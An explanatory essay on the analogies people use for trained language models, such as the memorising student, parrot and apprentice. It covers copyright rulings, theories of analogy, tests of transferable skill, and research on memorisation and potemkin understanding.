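# Copied homework, puppets and apprentices: analogies for machine learning and the tests of transferable skill

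## What can a comparison with human learning show about a trained system?

In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until its output fits a set of examples, without anyone writing out the rules. The best-known products are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers find out much of what a model can do only by trying it, so people can disagree about what the training has produced. They tend to argue by comparison with human learners, calling the model a student who memorised the exam answers or copied the homework, a puppet, or an apprentice. Each comparison implies an answer to whether the system has a skill that works beyond the cases in its training.

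### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions on numbers that stand for text. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that series, and a large model has many billions of them. They start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Software splits the training text into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and gives each distinct token a number. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

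Pretraining, the first and largest stage, corrects those guesses. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the network assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.02 after the first five words. The training software computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. Here the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. The software then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.03, the loss falls to about 3.5. The software repeats this across the whole body of training text. No one programs in the fact that Paris is a city, but weights that capture some grammar and geography give a lower loss than weights that capture neither, so the procedure favours them.

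A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning addresses this by running much the same calculation on a smaller set of examples that engineers have chosen, such as conversations in which a helpful assistant answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and the training software changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. Nobody has to supply an answer for the model to imitate. When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them.

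### The textbook comparison

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and a founding member of OpenAI, matched these stages to the parts of a textbook. Exposition, the prose that explains the concepts, corresponds to pretraining. Worked problems correspond to fine-tuning, because both they and the human-written "ideal responses" in a fine-tuning set show how an expert reaches a solution. Practice problems correspond to reinforcement learning, because the student gets a question and usually the final answer but must find the steps alone.

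This analogy is a good description of what the learner receives at each stage, but it gets worse the more closely one looks at the learning itself.

A pupil who opens a textbook can already read, but a model starts pretraining with random weights, so it has to learn the language and the subject in the same stage. Pretraining text also contains much more than exposition. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a copyright case about Meta's Llama models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that about two-thirds of the text for the first two Llamas came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's collection of web pages. The rest came from sources that included Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and two collections of books. Such text includes many worked problems and exercises with answers, so the model has already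 trained on a great many of them before the "worked examples" stage begins.

The first two stages of training also differ less than reading an explanation and following a worked example do, since both raise the probability of the next token in somebody else's text. Reinforcement learning, the counterpart to practice problems, differs from a pupil's practice too. A pupil who gets a wrong answer can go back and look for the faulty line. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the score applies to the whole attempt, so if a solution contains a mistake but still ends on the right number, the update makes the mistake more probable along with everything else.

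Whether this matters depends on what the comparison is for. An engineer deciding what kinds of data to collect can ignore nearly all of it. But it matters when someone argues that a model must understand algebra because it was trained on the exposition, the examples and the exercises, since that argument relies on how pupils learn.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard way of sorting the features of an analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her example was the old picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. She called the features that balls and gas molecules are known to share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the colour and shine that molecules lack, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features not yet known to be shared or different.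 This is the interesting part for a working scientist, because it suggests what to look for.

On Hesse's account, the shared features in an analogy must be causally connected to the feature one wants to predict, so counting resemblances is not enough. Moving balls exert pressure on the walls of a box by striking them, whatever their colour. A difference in colour therefore doesn't weaken an argument about pressure, but a single difference in how the collisions work might invalidate it.

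When a pupil passes an algebra exam, her teacher concludes that she could solve next week's problems too. The conclusion is usually sound because the teacher also knows that the pupil had not seen the exam, and that almost nobody can memorize ten thousand worked solutions and retrieve the right one. A language model may get the same mark, but that mark may be less informative, because the exam may have been in the training text and the model can store an enormous amount. The comparison with the pupil suggests testing the model on new problems, but we can't infer the result of that test from the comparison.

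### Schoolchildren in a copyright court

In June 2025, two American judges ruled within two days of each other and disagreed about how much weight to give a comparison of this kind. Both cases depended on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, and two mattered most here. The first was the purpose of the copying, which favors the copier if it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a different purpose. The second was the effect on the market for the original.

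In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors complained to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic had copied their books to train Claude. They argued that training a model on books was like using books to train a person to read and write, and so they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because authors have no right to stop people from learning. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. He reasoned that people and models both take in existing works, retain themes and solutions to problems of style, and produce writing that differs from what they took in. He also relied on the fact that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and that the authors did not claim any infringing text had got through.

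Alsup compared the system to schoolchildren when he considered the market factor. The authors predicted a flood of competing works. Alsup assumed they were right but held that it made no difference, because they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competitors. In his view, copyright does not protect authors against that sort of competition.

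In the Llama case, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with teaching children to write an "inapt analogy". A child who learns to write becomes one more writer, whereas a model is a product that could let one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time and with little of the creativity. He thought the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed in such a market, even if Christie's own books kept selling. Lost sales of this kind reduce the incentive to write, which Chhabria thinks copyright exists to protect.

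Alsup and Chhabria both found the use of books for training highly transformative, and their orders do not show that they disagreed about whether a model learns as a child does. Chhabria described the training procedure (remove a word, predict it, update, repeat billions or trillions of times) and added, "This is not how a human reads a book." He said this while rejecting an argument against Meta from a group of law professors, who had claimed that training has the same purpose as ordinary reading and so is not transformative.

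The two judges agreed on the purpose of training, although they worked from different accounts of how much of the books the models had stored. Alsup assumed, as the plaintiffs claimed, that the models behind Claude had memorised works almost verbatim. In the Meta case, the company's expert used prompts designed to extract training text and could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the model most prone to reproducing text.

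The judges disagreed about whether copyright law should care about quantity. Chhabria used the difference in scale twice. Under the first factor, it counted in Meta's favour, because a tool anyone can use can multiply creative expression in a way that teaching one student cannot. Under the market factor, it counted against Meta, because the tool can also multiply competitors. In Hesse's terms, scale belongs to the negative analogy, and the judges disagreed about whether the conclusion depended on it. No experiment on a language model could settle that, since it is a question about the aims of a statute. *Copywrong*, by the law firm MBHB, also finds the main difference between the rulings in their treatment of market harm. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls Alsup's comparison absurd because of generative AI's speed and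 scale, and also because it can memorise and regurgitate. The Alliance represents creators and had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the Llama case. Its point about regurgitation fits poorly with the records in both cases, in which users received little or none of the plaintiffs' text.

Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that such evidence would have to address whether Llama can write competing books, which books they compete with, and how far sales suffer. He also wanted a comparison between a model trained on copyrighted books and one trained without them, as in a controlled experiment. Anthropic won on training but lost on the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports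 a settlement of around $1.5 billion in August 2025. The settlement covered only past liability over the pirated works, so it did not depend on the comparison with schoolchildren.

### What the words do to their readers

Alsup's order should have used the word "memorise" more carefully. The authors complained that the models had memorised the creative elements of their works. Alsup replied that no one would call it infringement if a person read the modern classics, memorised them and then wrote in a blend of their styles. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) had warned about the word two years earlier in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, which followed a meeting of computer scientists and lawyers. In machine learning, a model has memorised a text if it encodes details of the text closely enough to generate something very like it, and researchers have ways of measuring how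 much a model has memorised. Imitating an artist's style does not count as memorisation in this sense. Training also gives no special treatment to the passages that a model ends up memorising, whereas an actor memorises a script on purpose. Alsup's reader and the model are therefore less alike than the shared word suggests, but his conclusion probably still holds, because it depended so heavily on what reached the users.

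Cooper and colleagues did not want to ban such words. They thought an imperfect metaphor is still useful if people notice where it fails, and that "learn" and "memorise" do little harm to readers who know them as technical terms.

*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) opens with a teacher at Texas A&M University who, in May 2023, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It wrongly answered that it had, and he failed the students. He seems to have thought of the program as someone who remembers past work, but it had no access to its earlier outputs. The same article describes a 2020 experiment in which Khadpe and colleagues introduced a conversational agent to users through metaphors that varied in warmth and competence. The more competent the metaphor made the agent sound, the less people intended to adopt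 it or wanted to cooperate with it. Warm metaphors led to more cooperation and longer conversations, but no significant change in the intention to adopt. A label can therefore change how people behave towards an agent, but the experiment measured willingness to use the agent and does not show what the labels led people to believe about its abilities.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, collects twenty-one concerns about describing AI in human terms, from distorted judgement in individual users to effects on institutions. Freire and colleagues suggest that even grammar plays a part. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", for example, the verb presents the program as a speaker. The paper is a narrative review, which gathers arguments and findings without trying to be exhaustive, and it does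 not estimate how common or how serious each concern is. Freire and colleagues do not reject every psychological description of a machine, but they ask that such descriptions be tied to particular capacities that someone has demonstrated.

The two court orders are better evidence of influence on law and policy than any of this. One federal judge gave a metaphor about children as a reason for a ruling, and two days later another judge made a point of attacking it. The metaphor shaped the reasoning, but the developer won on the question of training in both cases.

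### The comparisons that people use

The best-known related comparison is with a parrot. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means involving chance. A parrot and a model both get their words from people. We know that a parrot attaches no meaning to its phrases, but whether the same is true of a model belongs, at first, in Hesse's neutral column.

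The comparisons with students and workers are mostly about skill. A student who has memorised the answers to past papers scores well but struggles when the questions change. The homework copier stands for a model trained on another model's answers, which engineers call distillation. People who call a model a puppet mean that the skill belongs to someone else, perhaps the person writing the prompt or the people who wrote the training text. An apprentice also begins by imitating but is expected to learn to do the work alone.

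The parrot analogy differs from the others because the criticism in it is that the system attaches no meaning to its output, and a system could lack meaning and still have a skill that carries over to new cases. A pocket calculator attaches no meaning to the numerals on its screen, but it can add pairs of numbers that nobody has added before.

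## What would count as a transferable skill?

There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 separately. Suppose a tester gives a learner 8,000 of these sums, picked at random, with their answers, and keeps back the other 2,000. Several quite different procedures would score perfectly on the 8,000.

The crudest method is a lookup table, which stores each training sum beside its answer and returns nothing for any other sum. A two-digit rule adds the units, carries if necessary, adds the tens and stops. It gets all 10,000 sums right, but for 345 + 278 it gives 123 instead of 623 because it has no step for the hundreds. Column addition, as taught in schools, repeats the same step for every column, so it works on numbers of any length.

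Base nine is a harder change. It has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. In base nine, 27 + 36 is 64, because 7 and 6 make thirteen, which is one nine with four left over. Ordinary base-ten addition gives 63. Someone who knows why columns carry needs to change only one number in the procedure.

| Method | 8,000 training sums | 2,000 held-out sums | Sums of three-digit numbers | Sums in base nine, up to two digits |
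|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 0% | 0% | about 25% |
| Lookup table that also tries the sum in reverse | 100% | about 79% | 0% | about 30% |
| Two-digit rule | 100% | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| Column addition, carrying at ten | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Column addition, carrying at whatever the base is | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester could easily misread two of these columns. In base nine, 2,025 of the 6,561 possible sums need no carrying, so their answers look the same as in base ten, and a procedure that only adds in base ten can get them right. Many of the held-out sums are also training sums in reverse order. If 37 + 48 is among the 2,000 held-out sums, there is about an 80% chance that 48 + 37 is among the 8,000 training sums, and looking up each sum in both orders in a table of the training sums gets about 79% right without any addition. A careful tester would keep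 both orders of a sum on the same side of the split, and would score base nine only on sums that carry.

The question "Can it add?" has no yes-or-no answer for most rows of the table. The two-digit rule can add numbers up to 99, and school column addition can add any numbers in base ten. A neural network might not match any row, because it may use something like column addition for short numbers and something much less reliable for long ones. A useful description therefore gives a score and the range of cases it covers.

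### Performance and competence

Even a well-designed test shows only what a system did on one occasion. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated this performance from competence, the knowledge behind it. An adult will almost certainly fail to add two forty-digit numbers in her head but will probably succeed with pencil and paper, although her competence at addition is the same both times.

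Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, complains that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers put on puppet shows for them, the babies stared longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity but lacked the motor control to show it.

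That explanation doesn't account for every failure. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. To test this, researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure even when he didn't have to speak makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

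Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, and adapting the task to each. For instance, an image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer, as a person would, that a picture is meaningless noise. Anyone who blames a failure on such a limit should be able to name the limit, remove it and repeat the test.

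Sometimes a model fails a test because the test contains a mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. All six contained flaws such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, and the published scores substantially understated how well the best models solve well-posed problems. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in every set at least once in four attempts. One success in four is decent evidence that a model can solve a problem that is hard to guess, but the paper treats the average over the four attempts, which shows how often the model succeeds, as the better measure of reliability.

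### Six tests

No single score is enough to establish competence, but different tests rule out different ways of doing well without the skill. The most familiar test uses new cases. Success on the held-out sums rules out the plain lookup table but not the two-digit rule, because the held-out sums come from the same range as the training sums. The cases must also be absent from the training data, which is easy to arrange for addition but very hard for a language model trained on much of the web.

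Another test is to change the conditions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained why in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he distinguished habits, which people build by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they build by training. In a habit, each performance copies the one before. Recruits learn to slope arms by repetition, and children learn the multiplication table largely the same way. In an intelligent capacity, the learner modifies each performance based on earlier ones. Ryle's examples are marksmanship and map-reading, and he remarks that nobody expects a soldier to read maps without thinking.

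Repetition can produce more than a habit if the resulting procedure works in new circumstances. We therefore have to judge neural network training by its results, even though its enormous number of repetitions makes it sound a lot like Ryle's drill. The contrast does count against language models in another respect, because their weights stay fixed after training and earlier attempts affect later ones only while they remain in the prompt.

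Someone testing addition might change the length of the numbers, the base or the wording of the question. Success shows that the skill transfers to some new problems. Failure is harder to interpret, because the learner may never have heard of base nine, or may be able to add but not understand the new wording. The tester also has no complete list of changes to try.

A test of transfer to another task needs a control. If a model trained on addition scores 70% on subtraction, we still need to know what it would have scored without that training. If a copy without the addition training scores 65%, the training contributed about five points. A better control would be a copy trained for just as long on something else in the same format, since practice at reading numerals and writing digits helps with any arithmetic. A good control can show that the earlier training helped, but not exactly what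 carried over.

One can also measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. He argued that developers can achieve a high score on a fixed task with enough data or programming, so the score alone is weak evidence of the system's ability to learn. A pocket calculator is good at addition but can't learn, so it has no intelligence by this definition. Chollet's standard is therefore higher than the one for a transferable skill, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to measure intelligence in this sense.

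The cost of learning also gives a simple measure of transfer. Let n0 be the number of examples a learner needs to reach some standard on a new task with no earlier training on task A, and let nA be the number it needs after training on A. Then

savings = (n0 − nA) / n0

If the learner needs 1,000 examples without training on task A and 600 with it, the savings are 400/1,000, or 40%. Zero savings mean that task A didn't help, and negative savings mean that it interfered, as the habit of carrying at ten might when a learner starts learning base nine. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory the same way in the 1880s, by finding how much less work it took to relearn a list of nonsense syllables.

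The percentage saved depends on the target accuracy. A learner might need 40% fewer examples to reach 90% accuracy but no fewer to reach 99%. The formula also leaves out the examples used to learn task A. If A took 5,000 examples, the learner has used 5,600 in total to reach an accuracy it could have reached with 1,000 without A. That is worthwhile only if A is useful in itself or helps with many other tasks, and developers who pay for pretraining are betting on both.

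In principle, we could learn the most by inspecting the mechanism. Anyone who reads the five procedures in the table can see which will add forty-digit numbers without trying any. A trained network has no such readable instructions, though researchers have recovered recognisable algorithms from some small networks. But a network may not use the recovered algorithm on every input, and when researchers find no algorithm, their tools may simply have missed it.

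A model's outputs can sometimes reveal a poor mechanism too. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time, but it had nothing like a consistent map. When the researchers tried to assemble a street map from the directions, the result included nonexistent roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through the right-angled grid.

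The last of the six tests is source removal, which takes away whatever may be supplying the skill. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about a world whose calculators store sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to one hundred. They display an error when given two hundred plus two hundred. In his next essay, *Truly Part Of You* (2007), he turned the parable into a question for the reader: "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" If someone deletes 7 + 6 from one of those calculators, an expert has to type the answer in again, whereas a person who can count will work it out.

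Yudkowsky thought the test became stricter as the deletion went deeper. He believed he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. He was less confident that he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot everything about it, and he left open whether he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof.

Asking whether someone could regenerate what they know works badly for arbitrary facts. One reader commented that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language, yet people who speak the language know it. Another reader, who memorises as little as possible and derives the rest, pointed out that losing random pieces of his knowledge would quickly make it unrecoverable, because he has few other memorised facts to rebuild it from. If he couldn't regenerate something, that would be weak evidence that he had never understood it.

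*Artificial Addition* also mocked people who hoped that a machine would learn arithmetic by exploring the Web, or that neural networks would learn it without their makers understanding how. Both ideas look much better now, and *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), by an admirer of *Artificial Addition*, admits that the parable has not aged well. The regeneration question still applies, because it concerns what a system can do after losing knowledge, however it got that knowledge.

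For a language model that uses a calculator, the obvious removal test is to disconnect the calculator. Any drop in the score shows how much the calculator contributed, though the skill that remains may be more valuable. An accountant without a spreadsheet gets slower and makes more mistakes, but she still knows which calculation a problem needs.

### Do people pass?

People pass the first two tests for many skills. Someone who has learned to read can read a book that comes out tomorrow, in a typeface she has never seen. Transfer to other tasks is much weaker than teachers hoped when they defended Latin and geometry as ways to strengthen the mind in general.

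The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that belief in experiments published in 1901. In one, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres until they had improved a great deal. They then estimated the areas of other pieces of paper. On pieces in the same size range but of a different shape, they improved only 44% as much as on the practised kind. On rectangles of 140 to 300 square centimetres, they improved 30% as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only to the extent that the two have elements in common.

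A century later, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought psychologists still disagreed about far transfer partly because they hadn't agreed on what made it far. Their taxonomy, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), first classifies what a person has learned, how the experimenter measures the change and how much the person must recall without help. It then describes the distance between learning and use on six dimensions: subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and modality, such as written or spoken. Suppose a student learns about sampling in a statistics class and, a year later at home, recognizes that a poll reported on the radio is misleading. The two situations are far apart on most of these dimensions, and she also had to realize without a reminder that statistics was relevant. A test question that names the method to use removes that step, for a person or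 a model.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have pooled the results of experiments on activities that are supposed to improve thinking in general. In their 2016 meta-analysis, children who took chess lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on mathematics, reading and other cognitive tests than children who didn't. Most of the studies gave the comparison group no new activity, so some of the benefit may have come from novelty or extra attention. In their 2017 meta-analysis, children who practised working-memory tasks, which involve keeping information in mind for a short time, gained 0.46 standard deviations on other memory tasks but only 0.12 on more distant measures such as intelligence tests. A gain of 0.12 would take an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), which also covered music lessons, Sala and Gobet reported that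 the effects were smallest in the best-designed experiments, and close to zero in those that gave the comparison group another activity.

These programmes were short compared with a childhood at school, so the results don't rule out that some skills help people learn other things, as reading plainly does. But far transfer isn't a condition of having a skill. We call someone a strong chess player whether or not chess has improved her mathematics, and it would be unfair to require more of a machine.

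### The charge of a double standard

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues that critics of AI regularly make unfair demands of this kind. He describes critics who start out convinced that a machine cannot have some capacity. When the machine does something that would be evidence of that capacity in a person, they reclassify it as mimicry, so no result could ever count as evidence.

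Gilestro illustrates a double standard about errors with early language models, which often gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two. People took this as proof that the models understood nothing. Gilestro attributes much of the error to tokens, which give the models no direct access to single letters. People can't instantly multiply 347 by 892, but nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication. This is Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, and it seems to apply to the strawberry error.

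Gilestro also cites a 2025 paper by Loru and colleagues that compared how well six language models and non-experts judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while the non-experts did no better than chance. Yet by his account, the paper described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the non-experts' failure as the use of different indicators. The models' training text might have included information about the sources' reputations, so newly founded sources would make a better test. But that possibility doesn't justify such a favorable description of the non-experts' chance-level results.

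Gilestro accepts that researchers must check for contamination, meaning test questions that were in the training data. But he rejects the blanket claim that any success must be recall because the model has seen so much text. Human mathematicians also learn by seeing related problems. He finds a similar argument in the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston, whose detractors treated her education and access to books as reasons to deny that her intelligence was genuine. He adds that he is comparing only the structure of the arguments.

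The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. Given Sala and Gobet's results, requiring a machine to show far transfer before crediting it with a skill would be a clear case of this bias.

Gilestro lets critics remain sceptical but asks them to name a test result that would change their minds, and he sets three criteria. Someone must be able to run the test, it must count equally as evidence for a person or an animal, and the critic must specify it before the results come in. Tests of new cases, changed conditions, transfer and the amount of learning required can all meet these criteria. A test of mechanism fits less well, since teachers routinely credit pupils with skills without looking inside their heads.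 A critic can still treat mechanism as useful evidence about a machine, but requiring it would be inconsistent.

### Do machines make a different kind of error?

A test that is fair to people might still mislead us about machines if machines make different kinds of mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) puts this argument in mathematical form. For a concept such as the haiku, X is the set of all relevant texts, including poems and attempted definitions. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to every text in X that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct.

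People misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly must have the correct interpretation, because every human misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer. A good exam works like this. But a machine might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and answer every keystone question correctly but other questions wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

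The argument is a reason to doubt that passing the exam shows a model can use the concept anywhere else. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample of the same kind.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new ones and editing existing ones. They failed 40% of the generating tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and classified a little over a quarter of the examples incorrectly. The paper reports the classification error as 55% because it uses a scale where random guessing, which gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, scores 100%. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained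 an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

The argument depends on people who can define a concept also being able to use it, but the researchers didn't measure how often they can. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without deep understanding. It also criticises the lack of a human baseline, though its author doubts that people would do as badly as the models. The post wrongly halves all the failure rates, since the paper had rescaled only the classification scores in that experiment.

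Some evidence supports the post's view of students. A comment under *Truly Part of You* quotes a magazine account of the physics teacher Eric Mazur, who gave his students a simple test of concepts. They did well on textbook problems, but the test showed that two-thirds of them had not grasped the basic ideas of the course. Mazur said that they had "a bag of tricks, formulas to apply". If so, the textbook problems were not a keystone even for people. That doesn't refute the mathematics, which covers only what follows if a keystone exists, but it raises the question of whether a single definition is ever enough. Mancoridis and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a simulation in which models also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. This improved their later answers only modestly. However, the standard for those later answers was ten correct in a row, which a learner who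 is right 90% of the time would meet only about 35% of the time.

The definition of a potemkin also does not allow for slips. A single wrong answer outside the keystone makes f differ from f*, so the definition would cover a poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku. GPT-4o's failed rhyme may be closer to a slip than to a missing concept, because the model gave the right rule and spotted the violation. Rhyme also depends on sound, while a language model works with numbered tokens, and Firestone would want to remove that sort of obstacle before drawing a conclusion.

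A further experiment doesn't need the assumption about definitions. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, in fewer than 2%. Such contradictions are hard to explain by a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. The range suggests that the problem depends on how developers train a model and isn't common to all language models. All the models tested predate mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

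The researchers also had models write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade the answers. In one case Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. Across all the models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Each mismatch shows an error in the answer or the grading, but people also make both kinds of error when they check their own work. To find out whether machines make different kinds of errors from people, someone would have to give people the same tasks, keep those who defined the concepts correctly, and compare the questions they missed with the ones the models missed. If these people rarely missed any, passing an exam would be weaker evidence of understanding for a machine than for a person. If they missed as many as the models did, the study would be another example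 for Gilestro's list.

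## Is a trained model like a student who memorised the exam answers?

*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes two college students who prepare for a final exam with past papers. Extraordinary Ellie memorises the answer to every old question. Inductive Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and she gets about 90% of questions right whether or not she has seen them before. Ellie scores 100% and beats Irene if the exam reuses old questions, but she may freeze if all the questions are new.

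An examiner who doesn't know which questions Ellie has seen can't tell from her mark whether she learned the subject or memorised the answers. Machine-learning engineers therefore hold back some of their examples as a test set, like the 2,000 sums, and train the model only on the rest, the training set. They use the test set to estimate the generalisation error, the model's average error on an endless supply of new examples of the same kind, because nobody can compute it directly.

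A model overfits when it matches its training examples more closely than the pattern behind them. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, each with some random error. A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through all ten, but it will usually swing away from the line elsewhere and predict an eleventh measurement badly. Like Ellie, it has zero training error and a large test error.

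A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, part of its lead is probably luck. The usual remedy is to choose between versions using a third set of examples, the validation set, and to use the test set only at the end. Dive into Deep Learning says that the separation is less clear in practice, and that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation results.

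Contamination is a more direct problem. Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of new questions, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share *c* of the test. Its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that has memorised the answers to 25% of a test (c = 25%) and can answer 60% of new questions (a = 60%) would score 70%. A model that has seen none of the test and can answer 70% of new questions would get the same score.

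In the textbook's analogy, one student memorises and the other spots patterns. A neural network can do both, so evidence that it memorises doesn't show that it does nothing else.

### Learning labels that mean nothing

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that classical learning theorists did not expect a model that could memorise arbitrary data to generalise. If a type of model can't fit arbitrary labels, its success with the real ones means that it has found some regularity. But a model that can fit anything would have fitted the training data whether or not there was a pattern to find.

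Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They randomly labelled the pictures in image-recognition training sets, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "truck". Standard networks learned the random labels anyway, even when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise. A network trained this way can only guess at the label of a new picture, since there is no pattern to learn. Yet the same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, recognised new pictures well. *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that other researchers called this an "apparent paradox".

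The experiment showed that these networks can behave like Ellie, but not that they do so when there is a pattern available. Dive into Deep Learning concludes that a low training error in a network this flexible proves neither a low generalisation error nor a high one. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and find the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking.

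A network can also memorise some answers while learning the general skill. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition with some wrong answers in the training set. The models learned to reproduce the wrong answers but still added correctly on sums they had not seen. Reproducing the memorised errors depended on the mechanism that did the correct addition. The models were like a pupil who can add but repeats a few of her teacher's mistakes from memory whenever those sums come up. Larger models, or models that write out their steps, might behave differently.

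### Novels stored in the weights

The clearest evidence of memorisation in large language models comes from books. Researchers usually measure memorisation by taking a passage of 100 tokens from the training text, giving the model the first 50, and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had memorised some books so thoroughly that the researchers could reconstruct one from a single opening passage. For some books, the newer Llama models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate before the project.

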